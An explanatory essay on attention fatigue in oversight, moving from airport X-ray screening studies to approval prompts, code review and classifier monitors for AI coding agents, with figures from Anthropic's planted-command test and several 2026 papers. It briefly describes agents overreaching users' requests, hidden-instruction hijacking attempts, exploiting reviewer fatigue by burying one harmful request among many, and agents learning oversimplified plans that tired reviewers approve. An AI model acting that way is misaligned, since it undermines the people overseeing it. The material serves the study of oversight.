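European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. Screeners then take a ten-minute break or rotate to another job, such as searching bags by hand or helping passengers unload their belongings. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, suggests that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance rather than from studies of baggage screening.

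In one of her experiments, 71 screeners inspected images for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes and others without breaks. Neither group got worse at detecting threats over the hour, though those without breaks reported more distress. But at least one image in eight contained a threat, a far higher rate than screeners see at work.

Buser then ran a four-month study at an airport where screeners worked in a separate room. One group of 22 could screen for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired, which they did after 35 minutes on average. Their detection of projected threats fell over time only when they inspected many images per minute. Buser also summarizes an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which likewise found a decline only under a heavy workload. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images per minute, detection fell by 2 percentage points in sessions of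 up to 30 minutes.

Over time, the screeners in Buser's field study also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. This suggests that they became more reluctant to report a threat, as people do when targets are rare, rather than less able to see one.

Buser suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The field results may make long sessions look better than they are, because screeners who felt tired could leave, and those who stayed were probably coping best. A fixed 40-minute session would keep everyone at the screen, including those who felt tired. Differences between screeners explained 9.9 percent of the variation in detection, while time at the screen, workload and the other conditions Buser measured explained 1.8 percent. Detection fell only when the images came quickly, so a limit on bags per minute might protect it better than a strict limit on session length,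 but neither field study tested a bag limit.

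## Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software, edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Before some of these actions, it shows an approval prompt, which asks the programmer to allow or refuse a single action. Nearly all of the actions are harmless, as nearly all suitcases are. Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention by showing them fictional weapons. Without such tests, a programmer who approves everything may not notice the habit until an agent deletes something important.

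### How a click comes to stand for review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, handles permissions. When users approve actions themselves, it works roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system.
2. The action goes ahead if it is on a list of harmless ones, such as reading a file, or if the user has already written a rule that allows it.
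3. Otherwise, the software shows the user the action and waits.
4. The user allows or refuses it, and can also tell the software not to ask about similar actions again.

To review an agent's request for approval properly, the user has to work out what the action would do, whether it fits the task and what could go wrong, but the software responds only to the click. A programmer who approves a command without reading it clicks the same button as one who studies it, and because most commands are safe, both are usually right. The click becomes a proxy for review, even though people can click out of habit.

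Many prompts also give the user little to review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 incident reports analyzed in that paper, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information.

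Many people who review code carefully still click through approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code is no substitute for reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

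Developers who knew of the risks weren't more cautious either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. This could be because heavy users hear of more problems and see more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice how little they read.

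### Why 97 percent and 39 percent are hard to compare

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code users on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous ones, decides in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time.

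These rates can't establish that people think harder about plans, though they may well do so. A command that runs a project's tests gives users little to object to. A plan involves many choices, and a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way. If 3 in 100 commands and 39 in 100 plans deserved rejection, perfectly attentive users would produce Anthropic's figures. Users who rejected 3 percent of commands at random would produce the same approval rate for commands, so distinguishing them from attentive users requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

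There is better evidence that people tire of the prompts, because many turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

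### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic then tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, which an approval rate alone can't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

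The published totals are enough to work out every combination.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. If an objection from either had been enough to stop a command, they would have stopped the 937 that the classifier caught and 6 more that only the testers caught. That is 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier caught alone.

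A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had spotted these as often as the rest, so these commands seem to have been harder for people too.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 percent of the time. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful readers from the start. Anthropic did not publish the sizes of the two groups.

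The initial detection rate of 17 percent may matter more than the decline. A remedy that kept everyone as alert as they were at the start would still let five out of six dangerous commands through. Fatigue can't be the main reason for those early misses, because the testers had seen few prompts.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were easy for the classifier to recognize. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study. A tester may reasonably care less about deleting files there than in their own project, and may find it harder to tell which commands are out of place. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

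For these reasons, 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands at work. But even if programmers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier.

Anthropic's account of the experiment also doesn't report false alarms. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent, so it doesn't get its high detection rate by blocking indiscriminately. Users reject about 3 percent of prompts, but some of those rejections are unrelated to danger.

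Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

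### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Programmers also review an agent's finished code, usually as a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project). *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects. It sorted the 11,429 reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups.

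| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

A reviewer can also leave comments without giving a verdict, and about half of the latest reviews ended that way. This is one reason these approval rates are much lower than the rate for permission prompts.

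The 14.5-point rise in approvals comes from pooling everyone's reviews, so the busiest reviewers have the most influence on it. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's own reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. By that measure, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and the rest didn't change.

Elapsed time is a poor proxy for attention. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the number of comments fell by 22 percent. The pull requests probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue, but a company that took slower reviews to be more careful would have been reassured.

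Active working time may be a better measure of engagement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made subtle mistakes. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the mistakes. And if a company required a minimum reviewing time, a reviewer could meet it by opening the page and waiting.

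### Had the code improved?

Better code should raise approval rates, and the makers updated their agents during the seven-month study. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect evidence. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, which suggests the work wasn't getting easier. Approval also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June.

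That last comparison makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general. It can't rule out that the agents had improved, because better agents would raise approval of agents' code and leave approval of other people's code unchanged.

Yu and colleagues rely mainly on the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have approved more while still inspecting just as closely. But comments often point out problems, and better code has fewer problems, so a reviewer could read every line with the same care and write less. The fall in comments is therefore compatible with both rational trust and less careful inspection. So is the finding that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

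*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests made between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90 percent of new pull requests. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if reviewers were letting more bad code through.

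This is some evidence for the kinder explanation, at least at one company. However, He and colleagues call such measures coarse. A reversal records only a problem that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Even if the share of faulty changes stays the same, the number of faults grows with the number of changes. For a typical developer, reversals rose about 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

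The company's figures also suggest a cause other than habituation. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and to have approved the pull requests it didn't cover.

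### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

If attention is limited, asking less often might make people check better. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. If the reviewer has already handled ℓ requests and has a capacity of C, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 requests, and one in five from 65 requests on. Turan applied this to 125 mostly difficult actions. When the software sent all of them to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent only the riskiest 64 percent, even though the software then allowed some dangerous actions without review. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one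 harmful request among many harmless ones.

No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed formula. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the formula overestimates how much reviewers catch. Even early in a session, the testers caught only 17 percent, which is below the level Turan's exhausted reviewer falls to. If people start that low, reducing the number of prompts can't help much unless it also gets them to read the ones that remain.

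Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the effect of showing people fewer approval prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through, and participants were asked to approve the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

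| How people gave permission | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Approving only what a model passed on | 10 | 53.9% |
| Writing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither way of reducing the prompts improved protection. The rules performed worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Setting up rules may have made participants feel safer than they were.

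The experiment was too short to test the main argument for fewer prompts, since 18 requests are unlikely to tire anyone. Some approvals may also have been sensible. The overreaching action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88 percent of the first group allowed. A person could read that request carefully and still want the call made. Yan also recruited some participants later for the third group only, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

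Better classifiers could at least make the remaining prompts more relevant. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, gave AI models examples and counterexamples for each rule they had to enforce. This raised the share of risky actions that one model caught from 89.3 to 98.2 percent, and reduced the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6 to 4.8 percent. Beno, who works for a company called Agent Approve, used synthetic actions and did not measure how people respond to the prompts.

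An agent could also learn from a programmer's past approvals when to stop asking. *Hedwig* (2026) describes such a system, tested only on simulated programmers. When one of them approved 95 percent of decisions, the system checked in less often. Real Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts. If they do so by reflex, a system like this would treat those approvals as a preference for fewer checks and remove more of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners.

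Training agents on approvals carries a related risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents could learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans because tired reviewers approve them quickly.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

Anthropic's experiment also shows how a company could turn approval prompts into a performance check. The company could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command and record whether the user approves it, without ever running the command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' work and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and subject to Goodhart's law, and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

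Planted commands would have to look real, as projected weapons do, and be numerous enough to produce a useful score. If 1 percent of prompts were planted, someone who answered 100 prompts a day would need 100 working days to see 100 planted ones, which would give at most a rough score. Spot-checks also need incentives, and a programmer working alone has no employer to reward a catch or penalize a miss.

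The closest test on people is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Each participant completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. In another two, a defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code was correct.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 79 percent of the time, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have exposed the problem. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

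After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, which resembles the feedback that data labelers get from visible gold questions. They then resolved 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. The improvement is encouraging, but every participant got the feedback, so practice may explain part of it.

The effect of a visible failure seems to have worn off quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If one success is enough to restore people's trust, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep them alert. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but it needs a larger test. There seems to be no long-term trial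 of planted errors among people who oversee agents at work.

### Changing warnings and rotating reviewers

In the field study by Vance and colleagues, people habituated more slowly to permission warnings that kept changing in appearance. Approval prompts for AI agents could also vary their color, layout or wording, but nobody seems to have tested this.

This would probably help less in coding, for two reasons. Users may face hundreds of prompts a day, so even the variations would soon become familiar. And a new color can make people look at a command without helping them understand it. A prompt such as "this will delete 2,000 files" would address the second problem if the software could work out the consequences correctly. But Yan's participants all saw plain-language descriptions and still approved at least 40 percent of the overreaching actions.

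Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that none handles too many of an agent's pull requests. They also suggest that a second person look at the work of any reviewer with a long run of approvals, but they tested neither idea.

Rotation could help if people become careless through repetition, but it doesn't create more reviewing time. At the company He and colleagues studied, it would have moved pull requests from one busy reviewer to another. A newcomer may also know the code less well. For permission prompts, rotation could at best have kept testers in Anthropic's study at the early rate of 17 percent.

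A long run of approvals is a useful warning sign of inattention only where approval is not the usual answer. Someone who reads every prompt carefully and approves 97 percent of them has a 22 percent chance of approving 50 in a row. A reviewer who approves 42 percent of pull requests would approve ten in a row by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

### Replacing most approvals with a classifier

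Automated review has the strongest evidence of any of these remedies, at least for clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks it.

The classifier does worse on actions that are less obviously wrong. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't clearly agreed to let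 it overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) also lists unclear authorization among the causes of such errors.

Results from outside tests are mixed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards, so the classifier explains little of that result.

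Anthropic first described auto mode as no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Even after making it the default, the company advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones that customers depend on) themselves. A good argument for this division of labor is that dangerous actions would make up a larger share of what people review, which research on rare targets suggests would make them readier to object. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, and that a classifier flags 89 percent of the dangerous ones and 0.4 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 actions it would flag about 490, of which 89 would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would see a dangerous one nearly one time in five instead of one time in a thousand.

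The testers' results are a reason not to rely on that. They had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier had asked them about each of those commands instead of blocking it, and they had answered the same way, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been stopped. A classifier that asks an inattentive person about suspicious commands can do much worse than one that blocks them. In Yan's experiment, the people who saw only what a model had passed on did no better than those who saw everything.

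Auto mode therefore blocks a flagged action and lets the agent look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to take over when the agent has been behaving unusually badly, perhaps after hours of not watching it. Anthropic has not published figures on how well people judge the approval prompts they get at that point.
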